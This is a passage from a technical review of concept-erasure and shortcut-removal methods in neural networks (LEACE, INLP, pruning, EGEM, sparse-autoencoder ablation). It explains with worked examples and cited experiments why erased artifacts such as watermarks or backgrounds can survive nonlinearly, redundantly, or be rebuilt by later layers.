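| 3 | Present | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | Absent | 2 | 2.5 |
| −3 | Present | 0 | −0.5 |
| −3 | Absent | 0 | 0.5 |

When *a* is 3, the watermark raises the third unit's output by 2. When *a* is −3, it has no effect, because the unit outputs zero with or without the watermark. The watermark therefore raises the output by 1 on average, and LEACE removes only this average effect. It sets the second unit to zero and subtracts *b*/2 from the third.

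The third unit now averages 1.5 with and without the watermark, so the edit achieves linear guardedness. But LEACE subtracted the same amount for every value of *a*, which is too little when *a* is 3 and too much when *a* is −3. As a result, the watermark now raises the unit by 1 in the first case and lowers it by 1 in the second. This is the same pattern as in the two-unit code, so anyone who knows *a* can tell exactly which images have the watermark.

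The general formula has the same structure. The part of ReLU(*a* + *b*) that changes sign when *b* does is

½*b* + ½ *ab* / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

The first term is linear in *b*, and LEACE removes it. The second term has the same sign as the product *ab*. If *a* and *b* are independent and symmetric around zero, the second term is uncorrelated with both, so an edit that removes only correlations with the artifact does not remove this term.

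Any ReLU layer whose units combine the artifact with other features will contain some of this code, even if its weights are random, because the argument does not depend on training. Many transformers use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, for which the same reasoning holds approximately. In the first example, replacing ReLU with GELU changes the sum for watermarked images from 2 to 1.91 and leaves it at 0 for clean ones.

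Fel and colleagues checked the argument in a toy model, a small residual network with one ReLU block before the edit and one after it. The inputs were seven independent features, six legitimate and one unwanted, and the label depended on all of them. The edit deleted the direction of the covariance with the unwanted feature, so linear probes could no longer detect that feature.

The nonlinear probes were scored by R², the share of the feature's variance that a probe predicts. In the untrained network, which had random weights, a small nonlinear probe reached an R² of 0.94 to 0.95 after the edit. In the trained network, it reached 0.90 to 0.93 immediately after the first edit. The nonlinear code was therefore present before training created any pressure against a linear one.

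### Whether training strengthens the code

The 2023 *LEACE* paper suggested that researchers might build linear erasure into training but left open whether gradient-based training could "circumvent" the constraint by encoding the attribute nonlinearly. Training was able to do this in the toy model.

After the first edit, Fel and colleagues trained the toy network for another 6,000 steps and refitted the edit every 20 steps, as a researcher might after finding that the feature was linearly readable again. A model that could not use the unwanted feature would reach an accuracy of at most 0.608, and one that used it fully would reach 0.792. Accuracy right after each new edit stayed near 0.608 for the first few hundred steps. In all five runs, it rose to within 0.01 of 0.792 by step 600 to 800 and stayed there.

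Over the same period, the nonlinear code grew from 8–9% of the overall size of the activation to 27–29%. Training had strengthened an existing code, and the later block had learned to use it. By then, a nonlinear probe predicted the unwanted feature with an R² of 0.95 to 0.96. The R² of a linear probe, measured just before each refit, had fallen from at least 0.89 early on to between 0.12 and 0.27.

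The growth depended on two conditions:

- **The researcher keeps refitting the edit.** When the team fitted the edit only once, the network rebuilt a linear version of the feature in another direction. The nonlinear code was then unnecessary, and it shrank to 5–6% of the activation.
- **A nonlinear layer follows the edit.** When the team removed the later ReLU block, so that a linear classifier read the edited activation directly, the code reached only 11–13%. Accuracy fell to chance, because each refit also deleted some of the legitimate features.

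The second condition holds because the code is uncorrelated with the unwanted feature, so a linear classifier cannot use it to reduce its error, and training does not favor strengthening it. Even with a later ReLU block, the code grows slowly at first, because strengthening it barely reduces the error until the block can decode it, and learning to decode it barely reduces the error while the code is weak.

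It is unclear how often the edit has to be refitted to cause this. In a separate single run, refitting every 10 steps produced a strong nonlinear code, but refitting every 20 steps gave the network time to rebuild a linear one. In the five runs described above, however, refitting every 20 steps was enough to produce a nonlinear code.

It is also unclear whether the same thing happened in DINOv2. If training had moved the background into a new nonlinear code, the original nonlinear probe should have become less accurate. Its AUROC stayed above 0.98, so much of the nonlinear information was probably there from the start. A direct comparison would require nonlinear probes on a frozen DINOv2. The team applied LEACE to a frozen DINOv2 but reported only that the original direction fell to near chance.

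### Frozen models

Nonlinear information can also survive in other frozen models, without any training around the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues found such information in fixed GloVe vectors after INLP in 2020. The *LEACE* paper tested erasure only with logistic regression, which could not have detected it.

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) tested several erasure methods on frozen features, including a pretrained ResNet-50's features of the standard Waterbirds images. They reduced each activation to 128 dimensions, applied the erasure method, and trained new probes with one to three hidden layers. They did the same with BERT features of three text datasets.

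The table gives the balanced accuracy of the nonlinear probes, which is the average of their accuracy on cases with the concept and on cases without it. Chance is 50%. After LEACE and INLP, linear probes scored below 55%.

| Data | Concept removed | No edit | LEACE | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 89.9% | 87.3% | 85.5% |
| Biographies of surgeons and nurses (text) | Gender | 99.4% | 99.0% | 96.8% |
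| Tweets (text) | Dialect | 78.0% | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| Online comments (text) | Mention of gender or sexual orientation | 71.4% | 68.0% | 65.7% |

LEACE reduced the nonlinear probes' accuracy by less than four percentage points in every case. INLP reduced it somewhat more, but most of the information remained.

In Waterbirds, some of this probably comes from the correlation between birds and backgrounds in the training images rather than from ReLU codes. About 85% of the images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 2% of those with a land background. If bird and background each shift the activation by a fixed vector, the difference between the two backgrounds' averages is the background's shift plus 0.84 times the bird's shift. LEACE deletes this mixture rather than the background's shift alone, so some of the background's shift can remain as long as what is left of the bird's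 shift cancels it on average.

Linear probes cannot detect such a remnant across the whole training set, but they can once the bird is known. Pont and Garth trained separate linear probes for landbirds and waterbirds, which detected the background with a balanced accuracy of 92.9% before the edit, 86.2% after LEACE and 80.3% after INLP. The LEACE figure is almost as high as that of the nonlinear probe, which could reach a similar result by first classifying the bird. Fitting the edit on images in which birds and backgrounds are uncorrelated would avoid this problem, but it would not remove the codes that ReLU layers produce.

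Nonlinear information about an artifact does not by itself make a classifier rely on it. Pont and Garth also trained a small network to rearrange the Waterbirds features before LEACE, so that erasing the background would remove less information about the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 13.7% with LEACE alone to 74.5% with the added network, even though the nonlinear probe's accuracy on the background also rose slightly, from 87.3% to 89.3%. The bird classifier in this experiment was linear, so unlike the layers after layer 9 of DINOv2, it could not multiply features together.

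## Artifacts spread over many units and directions

An artifact can also survive an edit because many units encode it and the edit changes only some of them. Within one layer, this redundancy is mainly a problem for pruning, since a projection can remove any number of linear copies at once. But an artifact that takes different forms in different images can shift activations in several directions, and projecting out one direction leaves the others.

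### Many weak copies

Suppose a layer has 100 units and an artifact raises each of them by 0.5. Each unit also varies across images for unrelated reasons, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1. A single unit detects the artifact poorly, with an AUROC of 0.64. A linear probe that sums all 100 units does far better because much of the unrelated variation cancels out. The artifact raises the sum by 50, while the sum's standard deviation is only 10, so the means for images with and without the artifact are 5 standard deviations apart.

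With *n* units, the separation is 0.5√*n*, so pruning weakens the signal slowly:

| Units pruned | Separation | Best AUROC for a fresh linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 4.74 | 0.9996 |
| 50 | 3.54 | 0.994 |
| 90 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 |

To erase the artifact by pruning, a researcher would have to zero the whole layer, which would also erase everything else the layer represents. Scoring units one at a time wouldn't show which to prune first, because every unit gets the same low score of 0.64.

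Removing the artifact is much easier with projection. The average difference between images with and without the artifact is 0.5 in every unit, so the shift lies along a single direction. Deleting that direction removes the shift from all 100 units and leaves the other 99 directions unchanged. The direction has to be accurate, though. If the researcher estimates it from 1,000 images, half with the artifact, the formula from He and colleagues implies that a linear probe could still reach an AUROC of up to about 0.67 on new images.

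The example assumes that the unrelated variation is independent between units, which is unlikely in a real network. If this variation has a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of units, the full layer gives an AUROC of only 0.86. The ten units left after pruning 90% of the layer still give a fresh probe 0.79, so pruning lowers the AUROC by less than it does when the variation is independent.

Even when redundancy makes an artifact hard to erase, pruning may reduce the existing classifier's reliance on it much more than the probe results suggest. If a class score adds the 100 units with equal weights, pruning 90 of them cuts the artifact's effect on the score by 90%, even though a fresh probe still reaches 0.87. Further training could restore the effect by raising the weights on the surviving units. Small edits can also work well if they are made where the network has already combined the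 copies. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy than any of the methods it was compared with on two shortcut benchmarks, Waterbirds and MetaShift.

### Deleting one probe's direction

A projection removes all the copies only if it deletes the direction of the average difference. A probe's direction may cover only a few copies. In the 100-unit example, a probe that used ten of the units would be a decent detector, but deleting its direction would leave a separation of 4.74, the same as pruning ten units.

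*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-unit example. A layer stores a binary variable *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses only the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction changes the activation to (0, *y*). The original probe then fails, but a new probe can recover *y* exactly from the second unit.

Jiang tested this on small sequence models, not image classifiers. One task was to track parity, or whether the number of ones so far in a binary string was odd or even. In a Mamba model, a probe read the parity with a score of 0.987, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jiang deleted the probe's direction and trained a new probe, which scored 0.988. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, model and training run, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original.

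Jiang then applied INLP, which deletes one probe direction after another. In layers with 128 units, most runs reached the limit of 100 deletions before linear probes fell to chance. In pretrained models with 768 units, probes fell to chance within 256 deletions in only 4 of 16 cases. These counts probably overstate how many directions the quantities occupied, as INLP's counts did for gender in BERT. Parity has only two values, so by the theorem behind LEACE, deleting the one direction between the averages for those values would have blocked every linear probe on the data used to compute that direction.

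The experiment also shows that redundancy can hide a model's reliance on information. On parity and a similar task, deleting the whole INLP subspace removed between 78% and 98% of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 4%. Deleting only one probe direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which on its own might have suggested that the models hardly used the information. An image classifier that behaves the same after a researcher deletes one artifact direction may likewise be relying on copies of the artifact information in other directions.

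### Artifacts that take several forms

Even projecting out the average difference may not fully remove an artifact that varies. Suppose a watermark appears in the left corner of half the marked images and the right corner of the others. On the left it raises unit 1 by 4, and on the right it raises unit 2 by 4. The average shift is (2, 2), so the projection deletes only the direction in which both units rise together.

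| Image | Shift before the edit | Shift after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark on the left | (4, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Watermark on the right | (0, 4) | (−2, 2) |
| No watermark | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The two remaining shifts cancel on average, so the edit achieves linear guardedness. But each kind of watermark still keeps about 70% of its original shift. If both units otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1, a linear probe trained to tell left-hand watermarks from clean images reaches an AUROC of 0.98. A nonlinear probe can detect both kinds by measuring the distance from the clean average. If new images carry the watermark mostly on the left, even a linear probe for watermarks in general works again.

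Deleting both directions solves the problem. LEACE would find them if the labels recorded the watermark's position instead of only its presence, but researchers can only label variation they know about. Colour, size and wording can vary in the same way. In a transformer, which keeps a separate activation for each image patch, the artifact may also occupy different patches.

#### Gender in word vectors

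Work on word vectors gave early evidence that deleting a single direction can leave information behind. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing gender bias from word vectors by deleting one direction, estimated from pairs such as "he" and "she". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that after this treatment, words with stereotypically female associations still lay close to one another, as did words with male associations. Clustering the vectors by similarity, without labels, largely recovered the two groups. A classifier trained on some of the words could also predict the original bias of others.

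The direction between "he" and "she" captures explicit gender. The average difference between, for example, the names of stereotypically male and female occupations may point in a different direction, so deleting the explicit gender direction can leave much of that difference in place. Bias is usually measured by each word's position along the deleted direction, which cannot show what remains.

#### Chest drains in CheXpert

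Fel and colleagues compared single directions with larger spans on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. As with the New Zealand X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the artifact was the chest tube, or drain. In their 1,152 training images, 576 patients had both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 had neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. The test set contained 25 patients for each of the four combinations.

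The linear classifier on frozen RAD-DINO features reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% with ordinary training. Training it on balanced groups raised this to 56.0%, which served as the reference.

The team used directions mainly to penalize changes in the class score along them during training. For a linear classifier on fixed activations, this is close to projection, because a classifier whose weights are perpendicular to a direction gives the same scores as if that direction were deleted. With one direction, estimated from images labelled for drains, both the penalties and the erasure methods closed most of the gap to balanced training.

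The team also built spans of several directions without using drain labels:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They kept the 120 of its 12,288 directions that best separated images with and without a collapsed lung.
2. A language model looked at the images that activated each direction most. In one version, it judged whether the direction marked a tube or similar device, and it selected 24. In another, it judged more generally whether the direction marked something other than evidence of a collapsed lung, and it selected 38.
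3. The selected directions scored 600 X-rays. Within each diagnosis, the team paired high-scoring images with low-scoring ones. The average difference between the pairs gave the first direction of the span, and the main ways in which individual pairs departed from that average gave the rest.

Eight-dimensional spans worked better than single directions, both for these pairs and for pairs based on drain labels. With the language model's spans, several penalties matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training. The spans contained 98% of the labelled drain direction's length, so their advantage came from the directions they added.

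Fel and colleagues offer two explanations. Drains differ in side, course and position, so they may shift activations in several directions. Alternatively, the spans may have captured other cues that correlated with the diagnosis, such as electrode leads, printed text and image borders. Pairs based on drain labels gave a better result, but this doesn't distinguish between the explanations, since X-rays with and without drains can also differ in these other cues. The test set is also small. In a group of 25, one patient changes accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the standard error of an accuracy near 56% is about 10 points. The evidence that eight directions can beat balanced training is therefore weak, though the 23-point gap between balanced and ordinary training is less likely to be due to chance.

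### Soft pruning with EGEM

Unlike most of the methods so far, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM), from Linhardt and colleagues, doesn't need examples or a description of the artifact. It is meant for someone who has downloaded a trained network and has a few hundred images without the artifact. It aims to keep what the network does on those images and weaken its response to everything else.

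For a weight *w* that carries a unit's activation *a* to the next layer, EGEM minimises a sum of two costs:

E[a²](w − w_old)² + λw²

E[a²] is the average of the unit's squared activation over the clean images. The first cost penalises changes to what the unit contributes on those images. The second penalises any response to the unit at all, and λ sets its strength. (This form assumes that the unit's activation is independent of how strongly the rest of the network responds.) The solution is w = c·w_old, where

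c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

The factor *c* is the same for all of a unit's outgoing weights, so one can multiply the unit's activation by *c* instead. With λ = 1, a unit whose average squared activation is 9 keeps 90% of its strength. A watermark detector that barely activates on clean images, with an average squared activation of 0.01, keeps 1%.

EGEM scales every unit in the layers it edits, so it can weaken many copies of an artifact together, but only if each of those units varies little on clean images. In the 100-unit example, every unit varies just as much without the artifact as with it, so EGEM would scale them all equally. Scaling also doesn't remove information unless the factor is exactly zero. A factor of 0.01 shrinks a unit's signal and its unrelated variation by the same proportion, and a newly trained linear probe can compensate with a weight 100 times as large. EGEM therefore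 reduces reliance on the artifact without erasing it, and new probes would be a misleading measure of how well it works.

#### The PCA variant

A unit that responds to both the artifact and something useful will be active on clean images, so EGEM will largely preserve it. PCA-EGEM is meant to avoid this by applying the same rule to directions instead of units. The directions come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the clean activations vary along them. PCA-EGEM expresses each activation in these directions, scales each component by its own *c*, and converts the result back to units.

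Suppose that two units always rise and fall together on clean images, with an average squared value of 4 each, while the artifact raises one and lowers the other. With λ = 1, EGEM multiplies both units by 0.8, and the artifact keeps 80% of its effect. Clean images vary only along the direction in which the units move together, so PCA gives that direction a factor of 0.89 and the other a factor of zero, which removes the artifact completely.

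PCA-EGEM is a soft form of projection. It can weaken many directions at once without anyone having to identify them, which should help with artifacts that vary in form. But it cannot remove an artifact from directions that clean images also activate.

#### Results

Linhardt and colleagues tested the methods with 700 clean images per class. They chose the strongest pruning that lowered validation accuracy by no more than 5%, then measured accuracy on clean test images and on the same images with the artifact added to each.

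- **Handwritten digits (MNIST).** A three-pixel mark appeared on 70% of the eights in the training data. Adding it to every test image cost the original network about 30% of its accuracy. EGEM and PCA-EGEM almost eliminated the gap, and their accuracy stayed within 4% of the original network's accuracy on clean digits.
- **Skin lesions.** Coloured patches appeared in 1.5% of the training images of one class. No method removed their effect completely. PCA-EGEM was the only one to raise accuracy on images with patches by more than 10 percentage points, and it preserved accuracy on clean images. Retraining the whole network on clean images left accuracy with patches almost unchanged.
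- **ImageNet.** For the watermark and web address on cartons, PCA-EGEM was the most robust method in two of three comparisons, and retraining did better in the third. For a grey frame around mountain bikes, which had only a small effect to begin with, no method improved accuracy on framed images.
- **Film reviews.** A language model learned to associate an added sentence with positive reviews. Its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50% when every test review contained the sentence. After PCA-EGEM, accuracy was 90.1% without the sentence and 88.8% with it.

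PCA-EGEM also weakened a naturally occurring shortcut in a network trained to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. After the edit, collars mattered less, and the network detected more of the blond men and blond people wearing neckties. It detected fewer of the blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurred photographs. Hair was hard to see in those images, and weaker cues had been helping the network detect it.

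The comparison most relevant to redundancy again used MNIST, with 50 clean images per class and four artifacts: the three-pixel mark, blur, a colour shift, and removal of the digit's lower part. Plain EGEM worked well on the pixel mark, but accuracy dropped with the other three. PCA-EGEM kept accuracy high with all four.

Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the pixel mark affects only a few units, while the other artifacts affect many units that the network also needs. To check this, they added each artifact to 100 images of the digit 8 and measured how concentrated the resulting change in activation was. They divided the square root of the sum of squared changes by the sum of absolute changes. This ratio equals 1 if only one unit changes and 1/√*n* if *n* units change equally, so the 100-unit example would score 0.1. The pixel mark produced the most concentrated change, as their explanation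 predicts.

Plain EGEM can apparently fail even when an artifact is confined to a small part of the image. Removing the bottom of a digit is also a local change, yet plain EGEM handled it poorly. Four artifacts in one small network are limited evidence, but the success of PCA-EGEM supports the same explanation, since PCA-EGEM differs from EGEM only in the directions along which it prunes.

### Units that serve several features

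PCA can separate features whose directions are perpendicular. A layer that represents more features than it has units cannot make all their directions perpendicular, so some must overlap, which is called superposition. This can work because most features are absent from most images, so overlapping features seldom interfere.

For example, two units can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

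| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | 1 | 0 |
| Watermark | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Beak | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Pruning unit 1 leaves the watermark with 87% of its strength, and pruning unit 2 leaves it with 50%. Pruning both removes all three features. Projecting out the watermark's direction is again more precise, since it removes the watermark completely and leaves the wing and the beak with 87% of their strength. But it still does damage, because the wing and the beak now point in exactly opposite directions, so an image with both produces the same activation as an image with neither.

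In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found many such shared units in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The images that most activated a given unit often had little in common. Networks may also weaken an overlapping feature without erasing it. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a probe built from decision trees detected a suppressed feature in a toy autoencoder with an AUROC of 0.72, while linear probes were near chance.

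### Ablating sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo superposition. An SAE learns many more directions than the layer has units, and training encourages it to use only a few of them for each activation. Each direction, together with its strength on a given input, is called an SAE feature. To ablate one, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the activation and runs the later layers on the result. If an SAE feature responded only to watermarks, ablating it would be as precise as projection and as convenient as pruning.

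Joseph and colleagues compared SAE features with CLIP's ordinary units. For each kind, they selected all the components that were more active on average when the artifact was present, and set them to zero in one layer at a time. They used Waterbirds and a set of celebrity photographs. For the photographs, the task was to classify gender and the artifact was blond hair. The table gives worst-group accuracy at the best layer.

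| Edit | Celebrities | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Zeroing ordinary units | 78.9% | 22.4% |
| Zeroing SAE features | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Zeroing SAE features, allowing other groups to lose up to 4% | 86.7% | 36.6% |

SAE features worked better than units, but on Waterbirds the worst group's accuracy remained far below the overall 69%. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easiest to separate in early layers, before they mix with others. That would fit the MNIST results, where spread-out artifacts were also harder to prune.

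The method did better against words written on images, which can make CLIP name the word instead of the object. The team ablated 495 of 49,152 SAE features in the last layer. To catch near-duplicates, they included features with directions similar to those of the features they first selected. Accuracy on three collections of such images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points.

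Ablating a single SAE feature usually does much less. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ablated eight selected features in an aircraft classifier, testing each on the 50 images that activated it most strongly, and no ablation changed the predicted class. The features could be redundant, or the classifier could have given them little weight.

SAE features also may not be natural parts of the network. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several SAEs on the same layer, changing only the random starting point, and matched each feature with its closest counterpart in another SAE. Li then ablated each member of the pair and compared the effects on the output of two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Two effects counted as similar if they differed by at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and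 70% of the pairs had similar effects, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. A feature in one SAE may correspond to several in another, so the "watermark feature" that a researcher ablates may be only the part of the watermark that one training run happened to group together.

The same information can also appear in the SAEs of several layers, because residual connections carry it forward. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) trained each later SAE for language models only on what a linear map from the earlier layer could not predict. The resulting directions duplicated one another less.

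Many SAE studies measure shortcut removal with spurious correlation removal, a test that also comes from work on language models. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) trains a linear probe on data in which an irrelevant attribute is correlated with the task label, ablates the SAE features that contribute most to a separate probe for that attribute, and then measures the original probe's accuracy on balanced data. A score of 1 means the ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and 0 means it recovered none. If the probe's accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, and a probe trained on the intended label reached 90%, the score would be 0.5.

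The original probe stays fixed after the ablation, so a high score shows only that this probe has stopped using the attribute. Copies of the attribute that the probe never used could remain. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a stricter version that trains a new classifier after the ablation, which could use those copies. But the new classifier is still trained to perform the task rather than to predict the attribute, so it may not use information that a new probe for the attribute could read easily.

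## How later layers rebuild erased information

An edit acts at one layer, and the rest of the classifier runs on the result. If anything the later layers receive still depends on the watermark, they may turn it back into a signal that a linear probe can detect. This process, called re-derivation, requires no further training. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of methods for making language models forget, notes that bias information can return in the next layer even after an edit has removed the whole subspace that carried it.

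A layer cannot create information about a watermark from nothing, so re-derivation always starts from something the edit missed.

### Routes back into the network

A nonlinear layer can take leftover information that is encoded nonlinearly and make it linearly readable, as the ReLU layer did in the two-unit example. Fel and colleagues suggest this is why linear probes recover quickly in DINOv2.

In a transformer, attention can also copy the information from a part of the image that the edit did not cover. Many image transformers have a class token, an extra position that gathers information from the image patches and that the model uses to compute class scores. Suppose a researcher deletes the watermark direction from the class token after block 6, but one patch still has a value of 4 along that direction. If the class token's attention weight on that patch is 0.25 in block 7, and attention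 copies the value unchanged, the class token gets back a value of 1.

Later layers may also compute the artifact from features that merely correlate with it. In the New Zealand X-rays, for example, the diagnosis alone is a good predictor of a chest tube. A later layer that becomes better at recognising a collapsed lung therefore also makes the tube easier to predict, even if no trace of the tube itself is left. To test whether the signal is based on the tube or the diagnosis, a researcher can digitally remove the tube from an X-ray and run the model on the edited image. The signal would change only if it was based on the tube.

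An edit made inside a block changes only what that block adds to the residual stream, so the residual connection can still carry the information past the edit to later layers.

Applying LEACE to the whole running sum, at every position, closes some of these routes:

| What the edit might have missed | Does this edit block it? |
|---|---|
| A residual connection around the edited branch | Yes |
| Positions outside the edit | Yes, if the averages match at each position |
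| Nonlinear information about the artifact | No |
| Other features that predict the artifact | Only their linear correlation with it |

The condition in the second row is easy to overlook. Suppose a watermark raises a unit by 2 in the corner patch and lowers it by 2 in the neighbouring patch. The unit's average over the image stays the same, so an eraser fitted to image averages does not remove this signal, even if the researcher then applies the eraser to every patch. A later attention layer can recover the watermark by weighting the patches unequally. If it gives the corner a weight of 0.75 and its neighbour 0.25, the watermark raises its output by 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.

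### Erasing galaxy size from an astronomy model

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) measured, layer by layer, how AION-1 rebuilds erased information. AION-1 is a transformer pretrained on more than 200 million astronomical observations. The study used it to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, which indicates the galaxy's distance. The model's encoder has 12 blocks and keeps 585 activations per galaxy, 576 for patches of the image and nine for other measurements, mostly of total brightness. The encoder's weights stayed fixed throughout.

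The team erased spatial extent, measured by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central circle. Spatial extent is a legitimate feature rather than an artifact, and the model relies on it. When the team replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the R² of the redshift predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556.

They fitted LEACE to the average of the 585 activations after block 1 and applied it at every position. They then trained new linear probes on the average activation at each later stage and tested them on 13,551 other galaxies. The table gives the R² of these probes.

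| Stage | Extent, no edit | Extent, after LEACE | Redshift, no edit | Redshift, after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 |
| After attention in block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 |
| Output of block 2 | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.836 | 0.817 |
| Output of block 6 | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| End of encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 |

The edit made spatial extent completely unreadable to a linear probe, but a single attention step restored it almost in full. A control eraser of the same kind, fitted to randomly shuffled values of spatial extent, had almost no effect on the probe, whose R² was 0.902 right after the control edit.

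The recovery happened before the rest of block 2 ran, so attention must have produced it. LEACE equalised only the average over positions, so individual patches could still differ in ways that depended on the galaxy's size. In the unedited model, the attention step in block 1 raised the R² for spatial extent from 0.577 to 0.892, so one such step can evidently compute most of it from the patches. Attention in block 2 may have done something similar. But attention also computes its weights nonlinearly, so the experiment does not show which kind of leftover information it used.

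Zhang and colleagues caution that their probes measure only whether spatial extent can be decoded. The encoder may have recomputed the representation that LEACE erased, or formed a different one from which spatial extent can also be decoded.

Information about redshift, which the team did not target, recovered less fully. They report that the edit lowered the R² for redshift by 0.105 at the output of block 1 and by 0.054 at the end of the encoder, compared with 0.011 for the control eraser. The loss fell to 0.006 after the attention step in block 2 but then grew, because the later blocks improved the redshift information less than they did in the unedited model. Apparently, a probe could read size from the rebuilt information, but the blocks could not fully use it in place of the original.

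### How the depth of an edit matters

An edit near the output leaves fewer layers in which to rebuild what it removed. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured this in merged language models. A merged model adds the weight changes from two separately fine-tuned models to a common base model. Zhu studied the interaction between them, the part of the merged model's activation that the two changes do not produce separately:

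I = h(both) − h(first only) − h(second only) + h(neither)

Here h is the activation at a given depth with the indicated weight changes. Zhu subtracted I from the activation at one depth and measured the interaction again at the end of the 28-block network.

| Depth of the erasure | Size of the interaction at the end, relative to no erasure |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.84 |

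After the two earliest erasures, the interaction returned in almost exactly its original direction. Those erasures had practically no effect on the interaction in the model's output, while erasures at depths 20 to 25 reduced it. Zhu concludes that the network continuously rebuilds the interaction from the separate effects of the two weight changes, which the erasures leave in place.

An interaction between fine-tuned models is very different from a watermark, so the depths do not carry over to image classifiers. But the reason for the pattern may apply to both. If a later block can compute a piece of information from the rest of the activation, erasing it before that block may have little effect.

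### How a cue spreads through an image

Edits that cover only part of an image may instead have to come early, before the artifact affects activations at other positions. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) tested when such local edits stop working in image classifiers.

The experiment used pairs of images that differ only in a visual cue, such as the background behind a bird. Both images were run through the same network. At one layer, the activations from the original image at the cue's positions were then replaced with those from the image without the cue. The rest of the layer stayed the same, and the later layers ran on this mixture. Each layer was tested separately, always starting from the two intact runs.

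Two measurements describe the result. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect on the predicted class's score that the replacement removes:

W = (s − s_replaced) / (s − s_removed)

Here, s is the score for the original image, s_removed the score for the image without the cue, and s_replaced the score after the replacement. Suppose a watermark raises the "carton" score from 6 to 10. If replacing the activations at an early layer brings the score down to 6.4, withdrawability is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 9.6, withdrawability is 0.1.

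Locality is the share of the activation difference between the two images that lies at the cue's positions. It measures how far the cue has spread, but not whether the spread affects the prediction.

Wang and Lu count a cue as locked in at the first layer from which withdrawability stays below a threshold for a set number of consecutive layers. They tested a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16) on images from Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where both the scene and an accompanying object can serve as shortcuts.

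| Images | Network | Locality fell first | Cue locked in | Median depth of lock-in (middle half of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 61% (54–69%) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 57% (50–65%) |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 66% (57–75%) |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 62% (54–71%) |

In most cases, the cue began spreading to other positions while a local replacement still worked, and the replacement stopped working somewhat past the middle of the network. This depth varied considerably between images, and Wang and Lu used it to choose a separate correction layer for each one.

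In Waterbirds, the cue occupies every position outside the bird. Once a background has locked in, it can therefore influence the prediction only through the bird's positions or, in the transformer, the class token. Projecting the background direction out of the background patches alone at that depth would be too late to remove this influence.

The transformer's design explains some of the loss of withdrawability. If the transformer takes its class scores from the class token, replacing patches after the last block cannot change those scores. But this design cannot be the whole explanation, because lock-in was almost as common in ResNet-50, which has no class token and averages all positions at the end.

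Wang and Lu point out that "lock-in" means only that changing the cue's original positions no longer undoes its effect. An edit that covers every position might still undo it.

The best depth for an edit therefore depends on how much of the layer it covers. An edit to the artifact's own positions should come before the artifact spreads, while an edit to the whole layer leaves less opportunity for re-derivation if it comes late. But by a late layer, the network may already have used the watermark to strengthen its evidence for "carton". LEACE would remove the average of that effect, but not its variation from image to image.

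### Self-repair is a different phenomenon

When researchers switch off part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, which is called self-repair. This is easy to confuse with re-derivation, in which later layers make erased information readable again. The standard measure of self-repair is instead how much of the lost contribution to the output comes back.

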